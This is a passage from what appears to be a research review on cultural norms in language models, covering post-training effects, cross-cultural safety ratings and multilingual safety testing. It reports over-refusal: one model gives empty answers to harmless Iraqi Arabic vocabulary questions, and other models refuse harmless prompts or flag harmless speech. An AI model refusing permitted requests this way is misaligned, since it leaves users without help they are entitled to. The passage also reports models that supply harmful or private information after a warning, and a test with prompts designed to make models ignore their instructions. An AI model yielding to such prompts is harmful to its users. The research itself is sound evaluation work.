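A model does not necessarily follow the norms of the countries it mentions most often. People who write in English about customs often describe Japanese bowing or gift-giving because their readers find these unfamiliar, and they have less reason to explain customs their readers share. A model trained on such text could learn to use Japan as an example when discussing customs, yet still advise a worried employee as a Dutch or American colleague would. Frequent mentions of Japan are therefore poor evidence that a model's advice follows Japanese norms,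 though they are better evidence of where a habit comes from, because researchers can count them at each stage of training.

### What changes during post-training

Some developers publish both the base model, which has only been through pretraining, and the finished model, which has also been through post-training to follow instructions. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues asked eight such pairs their English questions. The table shows how often each model mentioned three countries before and after post-training.

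| Model | Japan | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 164 → 407 | 144 → 391 | 85 → 25 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 237 → 417 | 194 → 333 | 116 → 35 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 124 → 269 | 317 → 217 | 80 → 18 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100 → 250 | 202 → 285 | 71 → 23 |
| Mistral 7B | 98 → 233 | 146 → 580 | 73 → 34 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 98 → 321 | 385 → 304 | 32 → 310 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 183 → 489 | 399 → 247 | 35 → 140 |
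| Qwen2.5 72B | 180 → 343 | 606 → 386 | 67 → 192 |

Fernandez de Landa and colleagues conclude that post-training is decisive and that it sharply increases references to both Japan and the United States. Their counts support this for Japan, whose mentions rose in all eight models, but mentions of the United States rose in four models and fell in the other four. On average, Japan's share of all mentions of the twelve countries they tracked rose from 15 to 33 per cent, while the American share rose only from 31 to 33 per cent. The base models already favoured the United States, so its prominence comes mostly from pretraining.

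The last column shows that the American and French developers' models mentioned China less after post-training, while the three Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, mentioned it two to ten times as often as before. Before post-training, the Qwen models had mentioned the United States more than any of the other base models did. A developer's choices after pretraining can evidently shift a model towards the developer's own country.

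The developer of the OLMo models publishes intermediate versions, so researchers can compare the steps of post-training. The first step is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. In OLMo 2 7B, this step raised mentions of the United States from 97 to 520 and those of Japan from 64 to 130. In OLMo 3 7B, mentions of Japan rose from 35 to 395, while those of the United States rose only from 186 to 212. Later steps changed these counts much less in both models. Although both models come from the same developer, fine-tuning mainly increased references to the United States in one and to Japan in the other. This suggests that the outcome depends on the particular examples and is not an inevitable result of teaching a model to follow instructions.

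Part of the change in the counts between base and finished models could come from their different prompts. A base model only continues text, so to get answers, the researchers showed the base models sample questions and answers that named two countries, and they discarded replies that merely repeated those countries. The eight base models gave no usable answer 243 times on average, compared with 13 times for the finished models, and the base version of OLMo 3 failed 608 times. As a check, the researchers gave three finished OLMo models the same prompt as the base models, and Japan and the United States remained prominent. All of these comparisons were in English.

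### Different examples, different values

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the values that models expressed during post-training. They fine-tuned four base models (Llama 3 at 3B and 8B, Qwen3 at 4B and 8B), each on two different sets of example answers. At regular intervals they asked the models 550 questions on topics such as immigration, abortion and climate change. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed, and two of the researchers agreed with its classifications in 92 per cent of a sample of 100.

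After training on WildChat, a set of real conversations between users and GPT-3.5, Llama 3 3B was much more likely to give a neutral answer about immigration. The probability rose by 0.38, mostly in the first tenth of the training. After the same base model was trained on Alpaca, a set of machine-generated tasks and answers, the probability of a neutral answer rose by only 0.01, while the probability of an answer supporting immigration rose by 0.15. Because both runs started from the same model, the examples must have caused the difference. This is stronger evidence than comparing finished models can give.

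The next step, in which a model learns from choices between two answers, usually changed much less. Bhatia and colleagues tried three versions of this step on a widely used set of such choices. Most probabilities moved by 0.13 or less, although one method raised support on climate change by 0.27. They say the changes were small because the preferred and rejected answers in each pair usually expressed nearly the same values.

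This qualifies the earlier example, in which a 70 per cent majority of raters made a model almost always give the direct answer about an unsafe plan. That can only happen if the raters compare a direct answer with a discreet one. If both answers advise telling the manager at once and one is merely better written, the model learns nothing about discretion from the raters' choice. When the researchers built pairs of answers that differed in values, this step did change the models' values, and the size and direction of the change depended on the training method.

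The WildChat result also suggests how models from different countries could come to have similar defaults. GPT-3.5 tended to give neutral answers, and models trained on its conversations became neutral too. A developer in Paris or Hangzhou that trains on an American model's output may adopt some of that model's defaults, wherever its raters live. This would help explain why models in CCD-Bench did not group by their developers' countries. DeepSeek's choices resembled those of Anthropic's and Meta's models, while Qwen's were closer to those of Google's and OpenAI's. But nobody has traced the Nordic preference to shared training examples.

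Tracing a default to particular examples may be hard. Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, removed examples of unwanted traits from OLMo's fine-tuning data and retrained the model. This had little effect on most of the traits, including a liberal lean and a habit of presenting both sides. A model can evidently learn a trait from a set of examples even when the ones that display it most plainly are removed. A developer who deleted every answer that praises plain speaking might still get a model that recommends it.

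### What researchers infer about text, raters and national origin

The main reason to think that pretraining text is a source of models' default norms is its uneven mix of languages. English makes up 44.8 per cent of a 2025 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use. Hindi, with about 609 million speakers, makes up 0.19 per cent, while Japanese, with 126 million, makes up 5.2 per cent, or about 130 times as much text per speaker. In an earlier study, *Not All Countries Celebrate Thanksgiving*, Wang, Jiao and colleagues found that GPT models often answered questions in other languages with holidays, songs and opinions from English-speaking culture. They attributed this to the mostly English training data.

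Fernandez de Landa and colleagues found a strong link between a language's share of Common Crawl and the number of different countries that models mention in it (a rank correlation of 0.84 across the 24 languages). But the amount of text cannot explain everything. Russian and German each have a larger share of Common Crawl than Japanese, yet in other languages the models mentioned Germany 92 times on average and Russia 33 times, compared with 577 for Japan. What people write about a country, and in which languages, presumably also matters.

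A direct test would train otherwise identical models on different mixtures of web text, and none of these studies did that. The closest evidence is the base models' preference for the United States, which exists before any rater or example-writer has influenced them. This evidence doesn't identify which texts produced the preference.

There is even less evidence on raters. The experiments on post-training varied the example answers and the training method, but none compared raters from different countries. Bhatia and colleagues showed that training on choices between answers can change a model's values if the answers differ enough. Raters in Manila and California might push a model in different directions on obedience or conflict, but this is only inferred from the fact that people in those places often disagree.

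Kan, He and colleagues (2026) compared Western and Chinese models in *Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models*. They found that the Western models put values such as autonomy first, while the Chinese ones favoured harmony. They argue that pretraining leaves a cultural imprint and human feedback then adds another. This is plausible, and the Qwen models' increased mentions of China fit the claim about human feedback. But the comparison cannot show that both stages contributed, because a difference between finished models would look the same whether it came from the pretraining text, the example answers or the raters.

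Their result and CCD-Bench's can both be true, despite the apparent conflict. In CCD-Bench, Chinese and Western models alike chose Nordic answers most often, but two models can share a first choice and still differ in how often they make it. Rahman and Salam cite an earlier test in which the Chinese models Baichuan-13B and Qwen-7B were more collectivist than GPT-4. The labels may also overlap, since one study could count advice to talk until everyone agrees as harmony and the other could count it as Nordic consensus.

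### Western, American or Nordic?

"American" is the least accurate of these labels for the norms in a model's advice. On the Inglehart-Welzel map, the GPT models were mostly close to northern European countries, which are less traditional than the United States. In CCD-Bench, models chose the Anglo answers, which represent the United States and several other English-speaking countries, only slightly more often than chance would predict. The label does fit the examples that models give, since the United States is prominent in those of both base and finished models. It also partly fits their assumptions about daily life, since British and American options together made up 35 per cent of their choices in the test by Arora and colleagues. However, that test had no Nordic options, so it cannot show whether models would have chosen those instead.

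The label "Nordic" is more precise than the evidence supports. Nordic was the top choice in CCD-Bench, but that may partly reflect o3's writing. Some GPT models also fall in the Nordic part of the map, but their position changes with the wording of the questions.

"Western" is the best of the three terms because it implies the least, but it needs a qualification. *Whose Values Prevail?* (Qi, Papyshev et al., 2025) found that wealth, rather than being Western, was the strongest of the five WEIRD traits in predicting how closely models match a population's values. The models also matched East Asian and Russian populations relatively well. The match is still far from complete, as *Mind the Gap* (Shankar, S P et al., 2026) found gaps between models and Asian public opinion that persisted even when the prompts were in local languages.

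Qi and colleagues suggest that unbalanced training data is one cause, using a measure of internet freedom as a proxy for how much text a population contributes. The proxy is rough because countries with a free internet also tend to be rich. If wealth matters more than geography, people in poor countries have the norms furthest from a model's default, and a model that suits users in both Tokyo and Stockholm may still serve users in Addis Ababa badly.

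## Do cultures agree on what is unsafe, and do models protect their users equally?

Safety training teaches a model to decline what raters have judged unsafe. If people in different countries disagree about what is unsafe, a model trained on ratings from only a few countries may refuse some users content they find acceptable and show others content they consider unsafe.

### What people in 21 countries found offensive

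In *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) asked 4,309 people in eight regions to rate how offensive they found social media comments.

| Region | Countries | Raters |
|---|---|---|
| Arab culture | Egypt, Qatar, United Arab Emirates | 516 |
| Indian cultural sphere | India, Singapore | 554 |
| Latin America | Argentina, Brazil, Mexico | 549 |
| North America | Canada, United States | 551 |
| Oceania | Australia, New Zealand | 517 |
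| Sinosphere | China, Japan, South Korea, Vietnam | 540 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | Ghana, Nigeria | 530 |
| Western Europe | Germany, Netherlands, United Kingdom | 552 |

The 4,554 comments were all in English. Half were ones on which earlier raters had tended to disagree, 40 per cent mentioned a social group, and the rest expressed a moral sentiment. Each person rated 40 comments on a five-point scale, and every comment had at least three raters from each region.

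Comments about social groups split the regions most. Davani and colleagues took each region's majority verdict on a comment and measured the spread between the eight verdicts, on a scale where about 0.5 means an even split. The spread averaged 0.47 for comments that mentioned Christians, Jews, Muslims, transgender people, or lesbian, gay and bisexual people. It was 0.41 for comments that had divided earlier raters and 0.31 for those with a moral sentiment.

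The disagreements did not divide the West from everyone else. For example, majorities in North America, Oceania, Latin America and the Arab countries found a comment blaming feminism for the presence of transgender athletes offensive, while majorities in Western Europe, sub-Saharan Africa and the two Asian regions did not. But about four people per region judged each comment, so one different answer could have reversed a region's verdict.

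Averages over all the comments are more dependable. An earlier paper on the same raters, *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2023), found significant differences between 25 of the 28 pairs of regions. On a scale where 0 meant "not offensive at all", the average rating was 1.19 in the Arab countries and 1.13 in Latin America, but 0.80 in both Oceania and the Sinosphere. The differences remained after adjusting for age, gender and social status. Giving half of the raters a definition of extremely offensive language narrowed the gaps between regions but did not close them.

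Chinese raters stood out, with an average below 0.6. Norms about language may explain this, but recruitment may too, since more than two-thirds of the Chinese raters were aged 30 to 50, compared with fewer than half in every other country. People in countries culturally closer to the United States tended to take less offence, but this link was statistically reliable only when the researchers left China out.

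### How much of the disagreement is cultural?

Where people live explains little of why they rate the same comment differently. In the 2023 analysis, differences between individuals accounted for 39.5 per cent of the variation in ratings, compared with 2.9 per cent for countries and 0.7 per cent for regions. Country and region together therefore account for about one twelfth of the variation that depends on who is rating.

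Personal values had a clearer effect. Davani and colleagues measured how much each rater cared about avoiding harm to others. People who scored one point above their country's average rated comments 0.14 points more offensive, while the country's average had no statistically reliable effect. Two people from Lagos can easily differ more than the average Nigerian and the average German do.

Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, checked whether culture also matters in other kinds of safety data. They went through 1,062 candidate records and found only eight datasets that reported both the raters' demographics and where the raters came from. One was D3CODE, and the others covered conversations with chatbots, AI-generated images, hate speech and the severity of various harms.

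They assigned each rater to a cultural zone on the Inglehart-Welzel map, such as Latin America or Orthodox Europe, and fitted a multilevel model. This is a statistical model that separates the influence of the person, the item and the groups to which the person belongs. For ratings on a scale, a simplified version is:

H_ij = β₀ + β_D·D_i + β_C·C_i + u_i + v_j + ε_ij

H_ij is the rating that person i gives to item j, and β₀ is a baseline. D_i stands for the person's age, gender and, where known, ethnicity, and C_i for their cultural zone. The β terms in front of D_i and C_i are how much each characteristic raises or lowers ratings. u_i is how strict the person is compared with others of the same background, v_j is how unsafe the item seems to people in general, and ε_ij is the part of the rating that the other terms don't explain.

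Saakyan and colleagues fitted the model with and without the C_i term to find out what culture adds. If people in one zone are generally stricter, the model without this term attributes that strictness to each person individually. With the term, the model attributes the shared strictness to the zone, and the variation in u shrinks.

Adding the cultural zone significantly improved the fit in six of the eight datasets. On average, it reduced the variation between raters by 4.64 per cent. About half of that average comes from CulturalFrames, a dataset of AI-generated images, where the reduction was 18.5 per cent. Raters from each culture judged a different set of images in that dataset, so the differences between zones may partly reflect differences between the images. Without CulturalFrames, the average reduction is about 2.7 per cent.

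Demographics predict ratings only slightly better than culture does. Age, gender and ethnicity together reduced the variation between raters by 5.25 per cent on average, compared with 5.08 per cent for culture, when each was added alone. Developers who recruit raters of different ages and genders but from one country therefore account for one weak predictor and ignore another of similar strength.

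These percentages also understate the effect of culture on particular topics. The term β_C·C_i shows only whether people from a zone are stricter in general. If one zone were stricter than average about insults to religion and more lenient by the same amount about sexual content, the differences would cancel out and culture would appear to have no effect.

### The estimate that one item in ten is wrongly labelled safe

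Saakyan and colleagues looked for disagreement about particular items by dividing the map into four quadrants, based on whether a country is secular or traditional and whether it leans towards survival or self-expression. They called an item culturally sensitive if raters from exactly one quadrant would judge it unsafe, so a developer with no raters from that quadrant would label it safe.

The calculation allows for small numbers of raters. For each quadrant q, it estimates H_q, the probability that more than half of the people there would call the item unsafe. It then multiplies this by the probability that every other quadrant with enough raters would call it safe:

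S_q = H_q × (1 − H_first other quadrant) × (1 − H_next other quadrant) × …

An item counts as sensitive if S_q is above 0.5 for one quadrant. One comment asked how many more decades the Roman Catholic Church would need "to wise up". All five raters from traditional, self-expressive countries found it offensive, and none of the eight from secular, self-expressive countries did. H is therefore 0.98 for the traditional group and 0.002 for the secular one. Using only these two groups, S is 0.98 × 0.998, or about 0.98, so the comment counts as sensitive.

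About 10 per cent of the items in most of the datasets were culturally sensitive by this definition. Raters from the traditional, survival-oriented quadrant were the only group to object to more than half of these items, although one of the larger datasets had no raters from that quadrant.

Chance probably accounts for part of the 10 per cent. Suppose that 30 per cent of people in each of two quadrants find an item unsafe, so there is no cultural difference. If three of ten raters from one quadrant find it unsafe, H is 0.11 for that quadrant, and if two of three raters from the other do, H is 0.69. S is then 0.69 × 0.89, or 0.61, and the item counts as sensitive. A sample of three would include two or more people who find the item unsafe 22 per cent of the time. When Saakyan and colleagues raised the threshold for S to 0.7, which would exclude this case, the share of sensitive items fell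 to about 3 per cent.

But chance is unlikely to explain everything. DICES-990 is a dataset of chatbot conversations, each rated by about 52 people from the United States and India. Its rate was 13.1 per cent, although random errors are much smaller in groups of that size.

The estimate also applies to material that researchers selected because it was contentious, as in D3CODE, so the share would presumably be lower in ordinary chatbot conversations. The 10 per cent is a share of all items, so a developer with too few cultures among its raters would not necessarily miss one in ten unsafe items.

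Language models are not yet a good substitute for the missing raters. Saakyan and colleagues tested four small or older models. They prompted Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano to judge items as people from each quadrant would, and trained DeBERTa-Large and Gemma 3 4B on the human ratings. On D3CODE, the models did not consistently beat a rule that labels every item unsafe. The trained models were slightly better at picking out items that need human raters from several cultures. Gemma scored 0.72 out of 1 on this task, compared with about 0.67 for a rule that picks every item.

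### A joint test in ten languages

If a model handles some languages less well, it can also give their speakers less protection from harms that nearly everyone recognises. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this by AI safety institutes and government-mandated offices from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Singapore led the work, which ran up to February 2025. The models tested were Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, which newer models have long since overtaken.

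The institutes used ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. The full English set had 699 prompts, with 100 each on violent crime, non-violent crime and intellectual property, 148 on privacy, and 251 designed to make a model ignore its instructions. The institutes used only part of the set for some languages, including Cantonese and Farsi. An LLM judge scored the answers, and people who knew the language then decided whether each answer was acceptable.

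On average, people accepted 85.1 per cent of one model's answers and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Vij and colleagues do not say which model is which. The models generally did slightly worse in other languages than in English, but all languages stayed within about 10 to 15 per cent of it. The gap also appeared in languages with plenty of text online, such as Japanese and Mandarin, while French differed from English by only about 1 per cent. Both models were weakest against attempts to override their instructions and strongest on intellectual property in most languages.

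Tests would show some difference between languages by chance even if a model served them all equally well. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) calculated that if a system's true error rate were 10 per cent in each of ten languages, tests with 100 cases per language would still show an average gap of 9.2 points between the best and the worst, and tests with 400 cases per language would show a gap of 4.6 points. By the same reasoning, chance would produce a gap of 4 or 5 points in the joint test, given its error rates and about 700 prompts per language. A shortfall of 10 to 15 points is therefore too large to be mostly chance, but the ranking of languages with similar results means little.

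Privacy was an exception to the general pattern. The share of acceptable answers was about 8 per cent lower in English than in the best language for one model, and about 14 per cent lower for the other. Many English answers began with a warning but then supplied the private information.

The Farsi results show how politeness norms can get mixed up with safety. English refusals usually began by saying that the model could not help, while Farsi refusals often began with an explanation or offered a legal alternative without saying no. An indirect refusal can protect a user just as well as a blunt one. The Canadian team that assessed Farsi suggested that the indirectness reflects the training data, since Farsi speakers may find an outright refusal impolite.

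Other differences mattered more. When a user asked about a neighbour making unlicensed firearms, the English answer advised avoiding and reporting the neighbour, but the Farsi answer advised talking to the neighbour directly. The English answer about denying girls an education condemned the idea, while the Farsi answer said only that girls could benefit from schooling. One person assessed the Farsi answers, so these examples show what can go wrong but not how often.

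### Where the judge and the people disagreed

The LLM judge and the human assessors disagreed on more than 5 per cent of answers in six of the ten languages: Japanese (18.9 per cent), Telugu (15.0), Mandarin (10.6), Farsi (8.9), French (8.3) and Korean (6.7). The disagreements usually arose when the model opened with a warning and then gave harmful information, and the judge treated the warning as sufficient.

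In the Japanese team's results, the judge passed some answers that people found unacceptable but never rejected one that they had accepted. People found 81 of one model's 400 answers to prompts about crime, privacy and intellectual property unacceptable, and the judge passed 40 of those. It also passed 19 of the 30 answers from the other model that people found unacceptable. A developer who relied on this judge in Japanese would have overestimated the safety of both models.

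The judge could also be too strict about unfamiliar settings. Vij and colleagues describe a request for a ballad about a gunslinger who defends his town with illegal ammunition. The judge accepted the English version, whose hero had a Western name, but rejected a similar Farsi version with an Afghan name because it seemed to endorse illegal weapons.

Human judgement was also inconsistent. In Korea, four reviewers often disagreed, and some changed their minds when they saw an answer again. The human assessors could see the judge's verdict while they worked, which may have made them more likely to agree with it. The true rate of disagreement with the judge could therefore be higher than reported.

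### Does safety training in English carry over?

Developers do most of their safety training in English and a few other widely used languages, and hope it carries over to the rest. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, reviewed 50 studies and concluded that this transfer is unreliable. Safeguards are weaker in some languages, especially low-resource ones, which have little training text.

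In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause inside the models. They used small versions of Mistral, Llama and Qwen2.5, with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and a related model called AfriqueQwen. As a model processes a prompt, it represents the text as long lists of numbers. They averaged these lists over harmful English prompts and subtracted the average for safe ones. The result, r_en, is a direction that separates harmful from safe requests in English. Earlier research has linked such directions to refusal.

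They then calculated the same difference, r_L, for prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, and measured how much of the English direction it contained:

retained share = (r_L · r_en) / (r_en · r_en) × 100

The dot stands for a product that is large when two directions agree, zero when they are unrelated and negative when they oppose each other. For Swahili in Llama, the two products were 4.73 and 17.32, so the retained share was about 27 per cent. The share was below 10 per cent in the other 11 combinations of language and model in the main results, and slightly negative for Hausa in Mistral.

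Oppong and colleagues also compared literal translations of the harmful prompts with versions that native speakers had adapted to local life. Within each language, the models represented the two versions almost identically, with similarities of 0.95 to 0.996. The paper suggests that the models understand the harmful ideas but do not connect them to their safety training. The similarity alone does not show this, because two versions of a Twi question share much of their wording, and a model that barely understood Twi could still represent them alike.

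Other observations in the study support both explanations. Native speakers found that the models often repeated the prompt, switched languages or produced broken Amharic script, which suggests that the models hadn't understood. But Mistral also complied with a harmful request in fluent Swahili, so it must have understood enough to help. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) argues, as its title indicates, that the models detect the harm but fail to act on it.

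Safety tests can make models look safer than they are in languages they do not understand. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) reports that four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters identified what the user wanted in 99.2 per cent of English prompts, but in only 10.0 to 48.4 per cent of those in four lower-resource languages. The average share of harmful answers fell from 64.3 per cent in English to 52.7 per cent in the lower-resource languages, but many of the harmless answers were failures to understand or write the language. In the larger models tested, most harmless answers were real refusals.

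This makes it harder to interpret any finding that a model is safest in a language it knows poorly. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) found such a pattern and checked for this problem. They collected 1.9 million answers to harmful requests in ten languages from GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek models. Most were small or fast versions, such as GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast, and none is among the leading models of December 2026. They counted each combination of a model and its randomness settings as a separate configuration, which gave 61 configurations.

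Zhang and colleagues wanted to know whether an unsafe answer came from the model, the request or the language. They estimated the probability of a safe answer as:

P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The function σ turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming one half. θ is how reliably the model refuses harmful requests in English, and δ is how much that reliability changes in another language. β is how hard the request is to refuse in English, γ is the difficulty the other language adds to every request, and τ is any further difficulty it adds to this particular request. α is how sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones.

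If α is 1, the model's total is 1 and the difficulty is 0, then the probability of a safe answer is σ(1), or 73 per cent. If one request is harder in Bengali, with a τ of 1, the probability for that request falls to 50 per cent, even though the model is no less safe in Bengali overall.

In 22 of the 61 configurations, the model gave unsafe answers most often in English. These were all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek configurations and two of the five for Claude. Grok models answered unsafely 22.0 per cent of the time in English and 12.3 per cent in Bengali. Incomprehension accounted for only 2.2 per cent of Grok's answers, so it does not explain the gap. GPT and Claude models were generally safer in English. Many configurations were the same model at different settings, so the 22 represent far fewer models.

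When the researchers repeated the analysis with another set of prompts, 22 of 53 configurations again did worst in English, but that group included eight fewer Grok configurations and eight more GPT ones. The direction of the gap depends on the prompts as well as the developer, so nobody can assume that a model is safest in English without testing it.

Translation quality explained only about 1 per cent of the variation in τ. Native speakers did attribute some extreme values to serious mistranslations, and others to ideas that do not carry over well between languages or cultures.

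*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) reports that refusals transferred better between related languages, such as Polish and Czech or Portuguese and Spanish, and that training in English alone did not ensure safety in other languages, even for the same types of harm. If this pattern holds generally, speakers of a language with no well-resourced relative would benefit least from training in other languages.

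### Harms that translated tests leave out

The joint test and the study by Zhang and colleagues both used translated prompts, so they mostly covered harms that the original tests' writers had thought of. A model could pass in every language and still miss dangers familiar to local people. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) mentions fraud involving *jeonse*, the large lump-sum deposit that many South Korean tenants pay instead of monthly rent. A translated English list of scams would not include this fraud.

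Researchers have found similar omissions elsewhere. *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (2026) lists harms in Bangladesh that an earlier benchmark for Indian languages left out, including *hundi* (money transfers outside the banking system), food treated with formalin, and fraud through the mobile payment service bKash. The earlier benchmark had about 500 Bengali prompts, but they reflected life in India. Prompts in the right language can therefore still miss local harms if they describe another country. IndoSafety, an Indonesian benchmark, covers regional separatism, misreadings of the state ideology Pancasila, and claims about the supernatural.

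A model that lacks information about local products can endanger people who ask ordinary questions. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a case in which GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model from 2025, recommended toxic local products in Hausa as safe for humans. Someone who asks whether a market product is safe has no harmful intent, so training a model only to refuse harmful requests will not prevent this kind of error. The model also needs accurate information about the product.

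Local experts can find such gaps. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes UbuntuGuard, a benchmark built from queries by 155 African specialists, and reports that tests centred on English overstated how safe models were in other languages. It also says that AI incident databases draw mostly on English-language news. Tests before a model's release may therefore miss a harm that occurs in Hausa, and the databases may not record it afterwards. Some developers have begun to train guard models, which screen prompts and answers, on region-specific harms.

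Choi and colleagues also tested whether models notice a cultural problem that the user has not mentioned. In one Turkish scenario, the user asks for help with a larger task and mentions in passing that they plan to throw away bread, which many people in Türkiye consider disrespectful. Other scenarios involve giving chrysanthemums as a thank-you gift in France, where they are associated with death, or writing names in red ink in South Korea. The test has 100 scenarios for each of ten countries, and a model passes a scenario if its answer points out the problem.

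This resembles a user asking for advice without describing the local norms, although the scenarios do reveal the country. Choi and colleagues tested 37 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Those that resisted harmful requests well did not always notice cultural problems, so a developer cannot infer one ability from the other.

The scenarios may exaggerate how much some of these customs matter. Language models with web search proposed the taboos, and two native speakers per country chose among them. Lists of taboos on the web often come from travel guides, and a Korean who doesn't care about red ink might find a warning about it tiresome. The same score also covers violations with very different consequences, from an awkward gift to a breach of blasphemy law.

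### Harmless speech that models refuse or flag

Safety measures can also block people who have asked for nothing harmful. *Mizan* (2026), a benchmark for Iraqi Arabic, tested 27 systems, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which returned empty answers to seven questions about everyday Iraqi vocabulary. One question asked the meaning of *khosh*, a common Iraqi word for "good". The same seven questions failed in three separate runs, and allowing the model a longer answer did not help.

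Claude Fable 5 refused some questions in Iraqi Arabic but answered almost all the others correctly. It had a perfect score in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety that people use in writing and news broadcasts, so a test in that variety alone would have missed the refusals. None of the other 26 systems refused any questions, including two related Claude models without the extra safety measures. This suggests that the safety measures caused the refusals, although the empty answers came with no explanation.

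Some older models refused harmless prompts far more often. *IndicSafe* (2026) reports that Mistral 7B v0.2 refused 61.6 per cent of harmless prompts in Punjabi. The Qwen and Llama models in the same test refused roughly 22 to 33 per cent in most South Asian languages, while Grok 3 and GPT-4o refused the fewest.

*Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) measured how much usefulness models lose through safety training by comparing models with and without it. The test used harmless prompts that sound dangerous, in English and in translations into Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. An LLM judge picked the more useful of two answers, and the loss of usefulness was how often it picked the one from the model without safety training. The loss was larger in most of the other languages than in English. In many of these cases, safety training also improved protection less than in English. The judge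 may work less well in some languages, which would affect the comparison.

Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, two of whom work for a company that makes moderation software, tested both kinds of error in 11 languages. They used public sets of short statements, most of which native speakers had written or checked. Some are harmless but contain words that often occur in abuse, such as "We fought hard for queer rights." Others are hateful but contain no slurs or swear words. The table shows the results for two guard models from 2025, Qwen3Guard 8B and PolyGuard, in five of the languages.

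| Language | Qwen3Guard: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| German | 31.0% | 15.9% | 65.4% | 5.5% |
| Mandarin | 23.0% | 24.3% | 61.2% | 5.7% |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 69.0% | 15.9% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 19.9% | 77.1% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

Both models flagged harmless speech least often in Hindi written in Latin letters, as many people type it on their phones, but they also missed the most hate in that language. Looking only at wrongly flagged speech would therefore make these users seem best served. In Arabic, PolyGuard flagged more harmless statements than in any other language and also missed more hate than in any other except Hindi. Its developers had trained it on both languages.

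Sabadin and colleagues argue that both errors occur because the systems react to words instead of to what a message does. The results fit this explanation, but this was a somewhat unfair test of the guard models, which developers built to screen requests to a chatbot, not to moderate hate speech. In French, native speakers had also labelled 55 per cent of the supposedly harmless statements as hateful, so some of the errors counted there may be disagreements about what is harmful.

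## How much deference to authority do models advise?

A model that advises an employee to go along with a manager may also advise the same person to go against their parents' wishes. Researchers have studied authority at work, in the family and in the state, and their results do not support a single conclusion about how deferential models are. They have studied work the most, partly because Hofstede's questionnaire already provides a measure of power distance.

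### How a questionnaire becomes a power distance score

Hofstede's current questionnaire, the Values Survey Module 2013, has 24 questions with answers from 1 to 5. Four of them determine the power distance score:

- Question 2: in an ideal job, how important would it be to have a boss you can respect? (1 = of utmost importance)
- Question 7: how important would it be to have a boss who consults you on decisions about your work? (1 = of utmost importance)
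- Question 20: how often are subordinates afraid to contradict their boss? (1 = never, 5 = always)
- Question 23: should organisations avoid at all costs giving some subordinates two bosses? (1 = strongly agree)

Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, reproduce the formula from Hofstede's manual:

power distance = 35 × (m07 − m02) + 25 × (m20 − m23) + C

Here m07 is a group's average answer to question 7 (and likewise for the other questions), and C is a constant that shifts all scores equally. The score is high if people care little about being consulted, want a boss they can respect, think employees are often afraid to contradict the boss, and object to having two bosses.

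Suppose a group's averages are 2.4 for consultation, 2.0 for a respected boss, 2.6 for fear and 3.0 for two bosses. With Luther and Brown's constant of 16.6, the score is 35 × 0.4 + 25 × (−0.4) + 16.6 = 20.6. If the average for fear rises by one point, to 3.6, the score rises to 45.6.

Question 20 is about what people observe, not what they approve of, so a high score does not necessarily mean approval of hierarchy.

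### Eight models' power distance scores

Luther and Brown had eight models complete the questionnaire 50 times each, at the highest randomness setting. They told each model that it was "an average person answering a survey question". In further rounds, they added that this person was from one of six countries. The table shows the power distance scores when no country was named and for two of the six countries.

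| Model | No country | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 14.1 | 10.0 | 87.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 35.1 | 33.6 | 101.6 |
| GPT-4 | 58.0 | 51.9 | 52.3 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 26.1 | 42.1 | 67.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 40.1 | 25.6 | 36.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 16.6 | 47.4 | 38.1 |
| Mistral Large | 16.6 | 18.1 | 26.6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 66.6 | 41.6 | 101.6 |

All eight are older than the leading models of December 2026. When they are not assigned a country, their scores average 34, the same as when they answer as Americans. When they answer as Chinese people, the average is 64. On average, then, their default answers show about as much acceptance of unequal power as the answers they give as Americans. This fits Rahman and Salam's suggestion that many models reason non-hierarchically, but the default scores range from 14.1 for GPT-5 to 66.6 for Llama 3.1.

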